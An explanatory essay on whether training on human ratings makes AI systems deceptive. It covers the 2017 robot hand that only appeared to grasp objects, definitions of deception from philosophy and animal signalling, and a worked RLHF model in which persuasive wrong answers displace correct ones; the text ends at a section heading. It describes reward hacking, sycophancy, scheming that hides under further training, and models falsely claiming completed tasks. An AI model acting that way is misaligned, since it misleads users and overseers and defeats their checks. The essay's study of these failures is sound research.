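# The training process as deceiver: when optimization selects misleading outputs

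## What does it mean to say that a training process deceives?

Most current AI systems acquire their behaviour through training, which produces many attempts at a task, scores them, and adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. When the scores come from people's judgements, the system can end up producing work that looks right to those people but is wrong, even though nobody planned it. Writers on AI safety often call this deception, but deception ordinarily requires a deceiver who means to deceive, and it is hard to say who or what that would be here.

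A much-retold example dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human judgements, without access to the simulator's or the game's own score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), gives a first-hand account of one robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". The people judging the clips had trouble estimating depth, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

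The post presents the hand as a case of policies that "trick the evaluators". DeepMind (2020) wrote that the robot had "learned to fool the human evaluator" and used it as an example of specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies a stated objective but not its purpose. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, list it among cases of AI systems deceiving people. They add that this deception arose without the AI being explicitly aware of the evaluator, and they trace it to structural aspects of the training environment. This is an odd kind of deception, because tricking or fooling normally involves an awareness of somebody to fool, and this robot had no apparent notion that anybody was there.

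### How the training works

The method behind the robot hand, and in a later form behind most chatbots, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It trains a policy, which for a robot is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does next. The people whose judgements supply the training signal are the raters. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, training runs as a loop:

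1. The policy acts in the simulator, at first more or less at random.
2. Software picks out pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a rater, who chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour earns more predicted reward.

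The reward model is needed because people are too slow to rate everything the policy does. OpenAI reported that teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through some 70 hours of simulated experience. Raters saw only a small fraction of that experience, and the reward model scored the rest.

It does so by giving each clip a number. If two clips have total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

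$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal rewards give each option a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-reward option about 73%, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the rewards until these predictions match the choices raters made. Whether the hand was holding the object affects the calculation only so far as a rater could see it.

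Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistaken raters by assuming a 10% chance that any given response was random. Random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, but a bad camera angle pushes every rater's mistakes in the same direction, so the reward model cannot distinguish the shared mistake from a preference.

Training a language model works in much the same way. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three stages. Developers first train a model to follow instructions and answer questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. In the last stage, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The policy is the language model itself, which maps each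 prompt to a probability distribution over answers.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the model's answers in domains such as mathematics, where answers can be checked. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what the developers want.

### What is correct and what looks correct

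Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three kinds of reward, which helps show where training goes wrong. The oracle reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the rating that a person with limited time gives the answer. The proxy reward is the automatic score that training uses in place of the rater. For the robot, the oracle reward depends on whether the hand is holding the object, and the human reward depends on whether it appears to be from the camera's position. The proxy reward is the reward model's prediction of the human reward. All three presumably agreed on most clips, because otherwise the method would not have worked at all.

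Wen and colleagues' programming experiment has a measurable gap between reward and correctness. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program, so the researchers built a proxy that gives full reward to any program that passes the two simplest tests for its problem. The full benchmark has about 34 tests per problem, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all. A program that handles the easy inputs but fails on the hard ones therefore gets the same reward as a correct one. The proxy is crude, but it correlated better with the raters' judgements (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

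The raters in this set-up are careful and honest, but they have only ten minutes and test only what they think of testing. Training searches through many possible answers, and the more strongly it pushes towards high reward, the more it matters which wrong answers the raters miss.

### The traditional definition of deception

Philosophers usually start from the definition that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) contrasts this with the dictionary definition, which requires only causing a false belief. The dictionary definition is too broad. Under it, a white object that looks red under a certain light would deceive. So would a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a listener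 who thinks of C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers prefer to say that such a speaker misleads, a word they use whether or not there is any intention, but others allow that deception can be inadvertent.

The robot hand case seems to involve a false belief, though that reading is slightly charitable, since a rater can pick the better of two clips without believing that either hand has the object. Even if the raters were fooled, the definition also requires something that regarded their belief as false and tried to produce it. The policy turned observations into movements, and there is no sign that it contained anything about what raters believed.

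The philosopher Thomas Carson offers a looser definition, in which the deceiver need not think the belief false, so long as he does not think it true. A man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but persuades a friend that it is, deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. This seems right, and it removes the requirement that the deceiver believe the opposite. But the man still meant to persuade her, and the robot hand fails this condition of intention under either definition. Functional accounts of deception drop the condition and look instead at what a behaviour does or why it persists.

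### Outputs, processes and intentions

Much confusion comes from using the word "deceptive" for misleading outputs, for training processes that favour them, and for systems that represent that their outputs are misleading and act on that representation.

A misleading output is one that leads its audience towards a false belief, whatever caused it. Even a random process can produce one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a machine that flips two coins to complete a statement. One coin settles whether it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine will trade and won't admit it. Someone who judged only by the results would conclude that it was deceiving the user, but neither coin flip depends on what the user will think. Shkolnikov adds that weighting the coins to make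 this outcome more common would not make the machine deceptive, since the bias would come from outside it.

But it matters how the coins got their weights. Suppose a mechanism adjusts the weights a little after each round according to whether the user was satisfied, and users are most satisfied when they hear of no wrongdoing. After enough rounds, the machine conceals its trades most of the time. The coins still contain no knowledge of users, but concealment is now common because of its effect on them. This process favours misleading outputs. The robot hand is another example, because hovering in front of the object became frequent when raters approved of how it looked.

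A system with represented intent has an internal state that represents the audience being misled and helps cause the output. Shkolnikov proposes a comparison that goes part of the way towards detecting such a state. In it, a model that may or may not have made an illicit trade must report what it did. Denying a trade that happened protects the model's gains, while confessing to a trade that never happened gains it nothing. A model that leans towards falsehood in both situations is merely unreliable. If it favours the false report only when that report benefits it, then the benefit of misleading is evidently influencing what it reports. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism that would seem to explain it, and also found cases where what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for a deceptive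 answer.

The obvious test for the robot would be to move the camera. A policy that tracked what the rater can see would move its hand to block the new view, while one that had only learned to hover in one place would stay there, and the rater would see the gap. OpenAI's post reports no such test. Even if the hand followed the camera, the question would remain open, because a policy that received the camera's position as an input could learn the right movement for each position without any internal state that represented a person or a belief.

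### Plain errors and scheming

Most mistakes that trained systems make are not deception under any definition. Suppose raters watch a robot hand through a camera as it learns to grasp an object. At first it misses on all sides. The raters see most of the misses and mark them down, so training makes those rarer, but the misses hidden from the camera go unpenalized. Each remaining miss may look like an ordinary error, but together they are no longer a representative sample, because they are concentrated where the raters can't see.

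Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, draw a similar line for language models. If a model invents a citation because it has no access to the real one, they count that as an error, even if the citation happens to please the user. They call a false output deceptive when it recurs reliably in similar contexts, becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, and measurably changes what its audience believes and does. These criteria don't involve intent. Not every persistent falsehood results from approval, either. Park and colleagues cite language models repeating that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis, a claim the models could have copied from human writing.

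Scheming is at the other end. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes work with the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines it as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". OpenAI compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers the tracks. The trader hides a goal that the regulator does not share. The robot hand had no agenda to hide, and its training rewarded exactly the hovering it did.

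The difference shows up when someone tries to fix the problem. If a schemer's bad behaviour disappears under training, the model may have stopped scheming or become better at hiding it, and OpenAI stresses that the two look the same from outside. Giving the hand's raters a better sense of depth removed the reward for hovering. That is somewhat more reassuring, but further training could still produce some other view that the raters misread, without the hand concealing anything as the trader did.

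Real cases are not always easy to classify. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the most common failures in deployed models were simple ones, such as claiming to have completed a task that the model had not done. A model might make that claim, in the same words, either because raters who didn't check had approved of similar claims or because some internal state represents that the user will be deceived.

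### Who or what would the deceiver be?

Two of the four candidates for the deceiver are the training process and the trained model. The training process, meaning the whole procedure of data, raters or reward, and update rule, is a candidate because the raters' approval had its effect there. The trained model is another because it produces the misleading output and continues to do so after training ends.

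A third possibility is that the developers are the deceivers. They chose the camera, the raters and the time allowed, even if they wanted a robot that grasps things. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) discusses, under the heading "Deception Without Design", systems that deceived in tests although no researcher had made deception an objective and no reward signal had encouraged it. The robot hand fits only half of that description, because nobody made the illusion an objective but the reward did encourage it.

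There may also be no deceiver. On this view, the raters formed a false belief about a hand and an object, much as people might think a white wall under red light is red. "Deception" is then a loose word for a misleading appearance that training made common.

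## Can something deceive without intending to?

Biologists often describe animals as deceiving one another without supposing that they intend anything. The standard example is a firefly. Males of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly, and a *Photinus* female on the ground flashes back if she is ready to mate. Females of a different genus, *Photuris*, sometimes give the same answer, and when the male comes down they eat him. The philosopher Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, suggests that the most a *Photuris* female "knows" is that food tends to come down when she flashes.

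*Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) describes how the Western hog-nosed snake, which is not venomous, behaves like a venomous snake. If this fails to deter a predator, the snake plays dead and gives off a smell of decay.

Neither animal's behavior fits the traditional definition of deception, because neither seems able to intend for another creature to believe something false. If their behavior still counts as deception, so might the behavior of a robot hand that learned to hover in front of an object because raters approved of how it looked.

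The psychologist Robert Mitchell sorts animal deception into four levels:

1. The animal's body misleads, as with camouflage or false eyespots.
2. The animal performs a built-in behaviour, such as playing dead.
3. The animal has at least partly learnt the behaviour. Some birds feign an injury, which draws predators away from the nest.
4. The animal recognizes what another animal believes and acts on it. A chimpanzee may mislead others to keep them from finding food.

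It can be hard to tell from watching an animal which level it has reached. Artiga and Paternotte mention Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with a rival, Nikkie, and then limped only when Nikkie was around. Yeroen may have understood that Nikkie would think him injured. Or he may just have found that Nikkie left him alone when he limped, which would put him at the third level.

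A policy trained on ratings also seems to belong at the third level, because its behaviour depends on how raters responded to its earlier behaviour. The fit is imperfect, since a bird can keep learning, whereas a developer may fix a model's parameters before release. After that, the model's misleading habits are more like the snake's. A policy that represented an intent to deceive would be at the fourth level.

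### Telling deception from error

Any definition that drops intention needs another way to separate deception from cases where someone merely ends up with a false belief. Artiga and Paternotte call this requirement the error condition and regard it as uncontroversial. For example, subordinate tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give a predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant animals and gives the caller a chance at the food. But a capuchin may also give the alarm because it mistakes something for a predator. The calls may sound the same and cause the same flight, but only the capuchin that benefits from the distraction seems to be deceiving anyone.

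In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between mistakes and accidents to show two ways of misleading without deceiving. A man who shoots his neighbour's donkey because he thinks it is his own has made a mistake. If he aims at his own donkey but it moves as he fires and he hits the neighbour's, he has had an accident. Someone who tells you that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and believes it, misleads you by mistake. Someone who sends you a sad face instead of a smiling one because their finger slipped misleads you by accident. A language model that repeats a common falsehood from its training text does something close to misleading by mistake.

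### Misinformation that benefits the sender

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential answer in his 2010 book *Signals*. It starts from a measure of how much information a signal $m$ carries about a possible state of the world $q$:

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

Here $P(q)$ is the probability of the state before the signal and $P(q \mid m)$ is its probability given the signal. The measure is positive if the signal raises the state's probability, negative if it lowers it, and zero if it leaves it unchanged. A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that is not actual or lowers the probability of the one that is.

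Suppose a rater is judging an answer that is in fact wrong, and a persuasive explanation raises the probability of "correct" from 0.5 to 0.7. Then

$$I(m, \text{correct}) = \log_2 \frac{0.7}{0.5} \approx 0.49$$

so the explanation carries about 0.49 bits towards a false state. Meanwhile, the probability of "incorrect" falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which comes to about −0.74 bits. The two figures differ in size because the measure depends on ratios.

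An honest mistake can also carry misinformation, so Skyrms adds that the sender must send such signals systematically and benefit from them at the receiver's expense. The receiver's actual response must leave the sender better off, and the receiver worse off, than the response that would serve the receiver best if it knew the true state. The *Photuris* female gets a meal that she would have missed if the male had known what she was. A rater who knew that an answer was wrong would reject it, so a rater who accepts it has done the job worse, and the policy gets more reward than it would have from a rejection.

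This distinguishes deception from accidents fairly well. If sending a misleading signal regularly benefits the sender, something is keeping the signal in use, and receivers are not misinformed by chance.

Strictly, the 0.7 in the example has to mean that 70% of answers with this sort of explanation are correct, not that the rater feels 70% sure. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, points out that Skyrms's probabilities are objective probabilities given the signals the receiver has had, rather than degrees of belief, which a firefly need not have.

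Suppose that training gives every answer the same assured style, whether it is right or wrong. If half of all answers are correct, then half of the assured ones are too, and the style carries $\log_2(0.5/0.5) = 0$ bits about whether an answer is correct. A rater who has learnt from dealing with people that assurance goes with knowledge may still move from 50% to 70% confidence that an answer is correct. By Skyrms's measure, the style contains no misinformation, even though it has pushed the rater away from the truth about every wrong answer. To capture this effect, the measure has to be modified by putting the rater's own degrees of belief into the formula, which is a natural change.

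Another difficulty is that a signal can make both a truth and a falsehood more probable. Suppose a *Photinus* male starts with an 80% chance that no female is nearby, a 15% chance of a *Photinus* female and a 5% chance of a *Photuris*. An answering flash rules out the first possibility, so the chance of a *Photinus* female rises to 75% and the chance of a *Photuris* to 25%. If a *Photuris* sent the flash, it has made both the truth (a *Photuris* is nearby) and a falsehood (a *Photinus* female is nearby) five times as probable.

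The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis propose that a deceptive signal must make the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. But the male firefly's probabilities have become more accurate, because he has correctly ruled something out. As Birch notes, Fallis and Lewis therefore have to deny that the firefly deceives, although biologists treat this kind of case as a core example. That seems a serious drawback, even though their measure is tidier.

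Skyrms's approach has the opposite problem, because it can count honest senders as deceptive when they have too few signals. An animal with a single alarm call for two predators raises the probability of the absent one every time it calls. Martínez argues in *Deception as cooperation* that functional theories, and Skyrms's in particular, class some perfectly cooperative signalling as manipulative and deceptive. A one-sentence answer to a medical question has a similar limitation, since it has to leave out exceptions that apply to some of its readers.

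### Exploiting the receiver's habits

Birch looks instead at why the receiver responds as it does. A signal $S$, sent in situation $X$, is deceptive if and only if it meets four conditions:

- Sending $S$ in $X$ causes the receiver to behave in some way, $B$.
- The receiver does this because $B$ benefits receivers in some other situation, $X'$, which the signal makes more probable from the receiver's standpoint. Any benefit of $B$ in $X$ is not the reason.
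- The sender sends $S$ in $X$ as part of a strategy.
- Selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that come from receivers doing $B$ in $X$.

In the firefly case, $X$ is a waiting predator and $X'$ is a waiting mate. Males descend to a flash because doing so has led to mating, not because it has led to being eaten. When animals use one alarm call for two predators, fleeing has helped receivers in both situations, so the call isn't deceptive.

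The robot hand fits these conditions quite well. Raters prefer clips that look like a grasp because that preference makes sense when the hand really has the object. The camera view made a real grasp seem more likely, and the raters' preferences sustained the hovering. The word "strategy" fits less well, because Birch means a pattern of behaviour passed down the generations, and a policy in training has no offspring. But he allows for "some inheritance system or other", and each updated policy keeps most of the previous version's behaviour.

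Deception does not have to harm anyone under this definition. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they bring food, and nestlings learn to associate the call with being fed. Just after the young leave the nest, adults also purr in the minutes following an alarm call, when they have no food. The fledglings approach the adults and so move away from the predator. Birch considers this a case of deception that helps the deceived. Artiga and Paternotte had already argued that deception need not benefit the deceiver or harm the target, but they knew of no real animal examples and had to use invented ones.

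So a misleading answer could be deceptive even if it leaves the user better off. One example might be a false reassurance that gets someone to take a harmless medicine, if training reinforced it because of how people respond to reassurance.

### Misleading as a function

Under Artiga and Paternotte's simpler definition, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformed state in a receiver and does cause one. They define a thing's function as the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but pumping is their function because it explains why hearts exist. A speaker's intention can give a statement its function, so the definition also covers ordinary lies. A capuchin that gives a false alarm by mistake is not deceiving, because alarm calls exist due to the many times they carried true information.

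If being misinformed only means that some falsehood becomes more probable, then the honest animal with too few alarm calls again counts as deceptive, as Birch objected. Artiga and Paternotte (2023) reply in *Deception as Mimicry* that being misinformed requires a false representational state, meaning one that is about something in the world and is inaccurate. This state need not be a belief or involve concepts.

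They also now require a deceptive trait to work by partially copying something, as a stick insect copies a branch. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant. A bird cannot tell them apart, but it has learnt nothing false, so there is no deception. A lie is a partial copy of what an honest speaker would say. A language model's persuasive wrong answers also seem like good candidates, since they resemble what someone who knew the subject would write.

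Krstić extends the functional definition to people who do not realize they are misleading anyone. In Renaissance Venice, women used belladonna extract to dilate their pupils, because people found large pupils beautiful. According to modern research that Krstić cites, pupils dilate when people look at someone they find sexually stimulating. The belladonna therefore gave a false impression of arousal, which would explain why it worked. The women knew it made them attractive but could not have known why. If we reserve "deceitful" for people who intend to mislead, the women were deceptive but not deceitful.

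Krstić's analysis depends on distinguishing a behaviour's function from its result. The function is the most immediate effect for which selection favoured the behaviour, and the result is the benefit that follows from that effect. When a hog-nosed snake plays dead, the function of the behaviour is to mislead predators, and the result is that they go away. The Venetian women intended the result but were unaware of the function, while a con man intends both.

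A snake playing dead may also mislead passing animals that are no threat to it. Krstić counts this as deception too, even though fooling harmless animals does not explain why snakes play dead. By the same reasoning, a model's habit that training reinforced because it misled raters could be deceptive when it misleads users, who had no part in the training.

The belladonna example works only if large pupils attract people because they suggest arousal, and if the practice caught on for this reason. If Venetians admired large pupils for some unrelated reason, the false impression was a side effect and the women were not even deceptive.

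### Does training give behaviour a function?

The functional account applies to behaviour that emerged by itself during training only if natural selection is not the only process that can produce functions nobody intended. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson, 2016) defends this broader view, which Krstić adopts. It defines a trait's function as the activity that helped the trait to be reproduced or retained more than others in a population. This is called a selected-effect function because it depends on the trait's past effects. For example, a function of zebra stripes may be to deter biting flies, because that could be how striped zebras came to have more offspring than plain ones.

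Retention matters because some things undergo selection without reproducing. Garson's main example is synapses, the connections between brain cells. If a kitten can't see with one eye from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if the kitten can't see with either eye. Disuse alone wouldn't explain the difference, so the researchers who found it inferred that active connections were displacing inactive ones. A connection retained over others in this way acquires the function of doing whatever caused it to be retained.

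Learning by trial and error (operant conditioning) works similarly. An animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever. Only pulling the lever brings food, so the animal starts pulling it more often. Garson accepts that this gives lever-pulling a function, even if no member of the species had ever done it before.

Reinforcement learning from ratings closely resembles this. It makes highly rated answers more probable, and since the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt must add up to 1, some others must become less probable.

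That last point helps with a condition Garson adds to avoid attributing functions too widely. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks, because they don't form a population in the relevant sense. One rock's survival generally makes no difference to the survival of the others. Garson similarly denies that Hebb's rule, by which connections between brain cells strengthen when one cell frequently activates the other, can create new functions on its own, because connections can strengthen this way without competing. Answers to the same prompt do compete, at least in the sense that they share a fixed amount of probability.

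Garson's theory is about biology and does not claim to cover artefacts, so applying it to a neural network takes an extra step. But the reasons behind it seem to apply there too. Garson wants a theory of function to distinguish functions from lucky accidents, help explain why a trait is there, and make sense of malfunction. The raters' preference for hovering explains the robot hand's behaviour roughly as well as getting food explains why an animal pulls a lever.

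A more serious complication is that updates change parameters that many answers share. An answer may become common because it resembles another that raters liked, without ever having been tried. Its misleading effect then did nothing to make it common. That effect would be more like a side effect, as thumping is for the heart, than a function, unless the function belongs to a broader habit that both answers express.

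### Which effect did training select?

Even if the hovering has a function, that function may not be to mislead. Garson describes the function of lever-pulling as producing the reward, so by analogy the hovering's function might be to produce approval. Krstić prefers the nearest effect, which would favor the false impression over the approval it led to. But the alignment of the hand with the object in the camera's image is a nearer effect still. On the view of function that Krstić takes from Garson's later work, the function of the heart is to beat, and the circulation of blood is only a beneficial result. Similarly, the hovering's function might be only to produce that alignment, with the false impression as a beneficial result.

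It may be better to ask whether training would have reinforced the behaviour if it had misled nobody. For the robot hand, the answer is presumably no, since raters who could see the gap would have had little reason to prefer the clip. The answer is less clear for a confident tone. If most confident answers are correct, raters have good reason to approve of them, and a wrong answer in the same tone resembles the capuchin's honest false alarm. If raters' approval of confident wrong answers also helped to establish the tone, the tone would probably meet Birch's condition, which requires only that the benefits of misleading be part of the explanation for the behaviour.

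Whether a behaviour is deceptive also depends on when it happens. The first time the hand drifted in front of the object, it was an accident, even if it completely fooled the rater. Artiga and Paternotte make the same judgment about a sudden mutation that causes many animals to misuse a signal at once, which they compare to a collective error. The signal becomes deceptive only later, when it persists because it misleads. They see no principled way to decide how recent the relevant history must be, so we can't identify an exact round of training at which the hovering changed from an accident into a deception.

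The reward model raises a problem that the animal cases don't have, because the direct cause of reinforcement is usually its prediction and not a rater's mistake. That prediction can be correct, as when it predicts that raters will like the view of the hand and they do. This may not matter much in the robot's case, because raters kept judging clips during training and their errors shaped the reward.

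Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, which rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, is harder to classify. Such a program might later fool somebody, but nobody's false belief helped produce it. Strictly speaking, its function is to pass the tests, and any misleading is a by-product. This holds even if the researchers chose the tests to imitate what raters do, because a selected-effect function depends on what actually caused the behaviour to persist, which here was software running two tests. So a model can become misleading through training without being deceptive in Artiga and Paternotte's sense.

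### Who is the sender?

Skyrms's definition requires a sender that benefits, and it isn't clear what that sender would be in training. The firefly gets a meal, but a policy gets only reward, a number that the training software uses to alter the policy, and the next update replaces the version that earned it. The tendency to give a certain answer is an odd sort of sender, though it does persist, somewhat as a gene does, and one might say that it benefits by becoming more common. The developers could benefit if pleasing answers sell, but the robot's developers didn't get what they wanted, because the robot put its hand in front of a camera instead of grasping the object.

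Artiga and Paternotte largely avoid this question because their definition leaves out costs and benefits. They count a behaviour as deceptive if it persisted because it misled, no matter who gained. Their definition can also be applied to a state, such as the position of the hand, without identifying an agent. Birch doesn't require a benefit either, but does require a sender with a strategy.

This is an advantage, but it leaves open who the deceiver is. One can accept that the view of the hand was deceptive without being able to name anyone or anything that deceived the raters. Similarly, biologists call mimics deceptive without having to settle whether natural selection itself deceives anyone, or whether farmers do when their weeding produces weeds that look like crops.

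Krstić regards the phrase "my memory deceived me" as personifying the process that produced the false belief. "The training process deceived the raters" could be a phrase of the same kind. It is somewhat better justified, since training can favour a behaviour because it misleads, while an ordinary lapse of memory involves no such selection. But the behaviour acquires the function of misleading, and nothing in the functional account gives that function to the process that selected it.

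### The case for requiring intention

Traditionalists such as Thomas Carson and James Mahon, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the definition of deception, would call all of this just unintentional misleading. Intention already separates deception from accidents and mistakes, without requiring a theory of functions or knowledge of a behaviour's history. On this view, a Venetian woman who did not know she was giving a false impression did not deceive anyone, and it seems strange to insist that she did.

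Traditionalists can accept the facts about fireflies and treat "biological deception" as a technical term, like "biological altruism", which implies nothing about motives. Birch's own account lends itself to this reading, since he introduces deception in animals as a biological analogue of the human kind, calls it a term of art in behavioural ecology, and gives little weight to ordinary intuitions about the word. Someone could accept his whole definition and still hold that people deceive only on purpose.

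Artiga and Paternotte argue that a single account for both is preferable. One of their reasons is that it is hard to tell whether some animals, such as monkeys, intend to deceive, and a definition that depends on intention cannot classify their behavior until we know. Trained models raise the same difficulty. But this is not decisive, because a definition can be right even when it is hard to apply. If Yeroen had to intend to fool Nikkie for his limp to be deception, then perhaps we simply don't know whether it was.

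Another objection to Krstić's argument about people is that it is circular. The belladonna case is supposed to support the functional account, but the main reason for calling it deception seems to be that account. Krstić replies that the case also counts as deception under rival theories of biological deception. The women sent a false signal and benefited from it, which meets Skyrms's conditions, and they exploited a response that is useful in a different situation, which meets Birch's. There are also parallels among animals, such as head colouring that makes horns look bigger.

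This reply shows that the verdict doesn't depend on the details of Krstić's definition. It should not persuade Mahon or Carson, because the rival theories also don't require intention, and the dispute is over whether theories of that type apply to people at all. A better argument may be that people often feel tricked when they discover that someone has put on a false personality to be liked, even if that person meant no deception. But people can also feel tricked by an optical illusion, so the feeling may not show that anyone deceived them.

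Both sides can accept that raters misread the image of the robot hand, that this reinforced the hovering, and that nothing intended it. They disagree about whether this counts as deception, and the answer depends partly on why one wants to use the word. Intention matters a great deal for blame, but someone trying to predict which errors will survive training may care more about which ones raters approve.

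### Definitions in AI research

Some AI researchers define deception functionally. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They say an AI system need not literally have beliefs or goals to meet this definition, only behave in regular patterns that tend to create false beliefs in users. Chen and colleagues take their definition from the study of animal signals. Their criteria include a benefit to the system, just as Skyrms's include a benefit to the sender, which raises the same question about what could benefit a policy.

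Both definitions differ slightly from Artiga and Paternotte's, because neither requires the misleading effect to explain why the behaviour persisted. A program rewarded only for passing two tests could meet Park and colleagues' definition if it regularly left people with false beliefs, even if no one's false belief had played a part in its training.

A selected-effect account also conflicts with Shkolnikov's view of the coin-flipping machine. If users' satisfaction adjusted the weights, then concealment has the function of misleading, even though the bias came from outside the machine. If somebody had filed the same coins by hand for fun, without meaning to mislead anyone, the concealment would have no such function.

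## How does training on human ratings select misleading answers?

RLHF makes some answers more common and others rarer, and in a simplified model of the process we can calculate by how much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses such a model to explain why training on ratings often makes language models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user's stated or implied view even when it is false. The paper's main result applies to any trait an answer can have, including being both wrong and persuasive.

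### How reward changes the mix of answers

Before training on ratings, the model has a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt some probability. Training then pushes the policy towards answers with a high reward $r(y)$, but it usually also penalizes the policy for moving far from where it began. For each prompt, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

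$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure, since a larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty for moving away from the base policy.

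The best policy under this objective is the base policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r(y)}$:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve this formula for $r(y)$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

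$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The choice of policy affects only the second part, which is best when the divergence is zero, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

Now let $g$ be any trait, scored 1 if an answer has it and 0 if not. After training, its average is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the average before training gives

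$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

A trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ among the base policy's answers. Whether an answer is true matters only insofar as it affects the reward $r$.

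### Three kinds of answer

Suppose 50% of the base policy's answers to a question are correct, 40% are wrong and hesitant, and 10% are wrong and persuasive. Raters recognize that the hesitant answers are wrong, so those get a reward of 0. Correct answers get 1, and persuasive wrong answers get 1.5, perhaps because the persuasive ones leave out the caveats that make a correct answer less satisfying to read.

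| Optimization pressure | Correct | Hesitant, wrong | Persuasive, wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy ($\beta = 0$) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.65 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 62% | 18% | 20% | 0.92 |
| $\beta = 4$ | 40% | 1% | 59% | 1.29 |

At $\beta = 1$, for instance, the weights are $0.5e^{1} \approx 1.36$, $0.4e^{0} = 0.4$ and $0.1e^{1.5} \approx 0.45$. They add up to about 2.21, so correct answers have a share of 1.36/2.21, or 62%.

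As $\beta$ grows, correctness first rises and then falls. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait's average changes with $\beta$ at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. Correct answers get a reward of 1, so they become more common while the average reward is below 1. Hesitant answers keep it below 1 at first. At $\beta \approx 1.39$ the average reaches 1 and correctness peaks at 62.5%. After that, correct answers get less than the average reward and become less common, and from about $\beta = 3.15$ the model is right less often than before training. The average reward rises the whole time, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

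Even at $\beta = 1$, where the model has become more accurate, its remaining errors are harder to catch. In the base policy, 20% of the wrong answers are persuasive, compared with 53% at $\beta = 1$. Testing whether people are fooled more often after real training requires experiments with human judges.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the late collapse in correctness depends on raters preferring persuasive wrong answers to correct ones. If persuasive wrong answers scored 0.9 instead of 1.5, the share of correct answers would reach 87% at $\beta = 4$ and keep rising. The share of persuasive wrong answers would still rise at first, from 10% to about 13%, because they too would gain probability from the hesitant answers.

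### The same equation in biology

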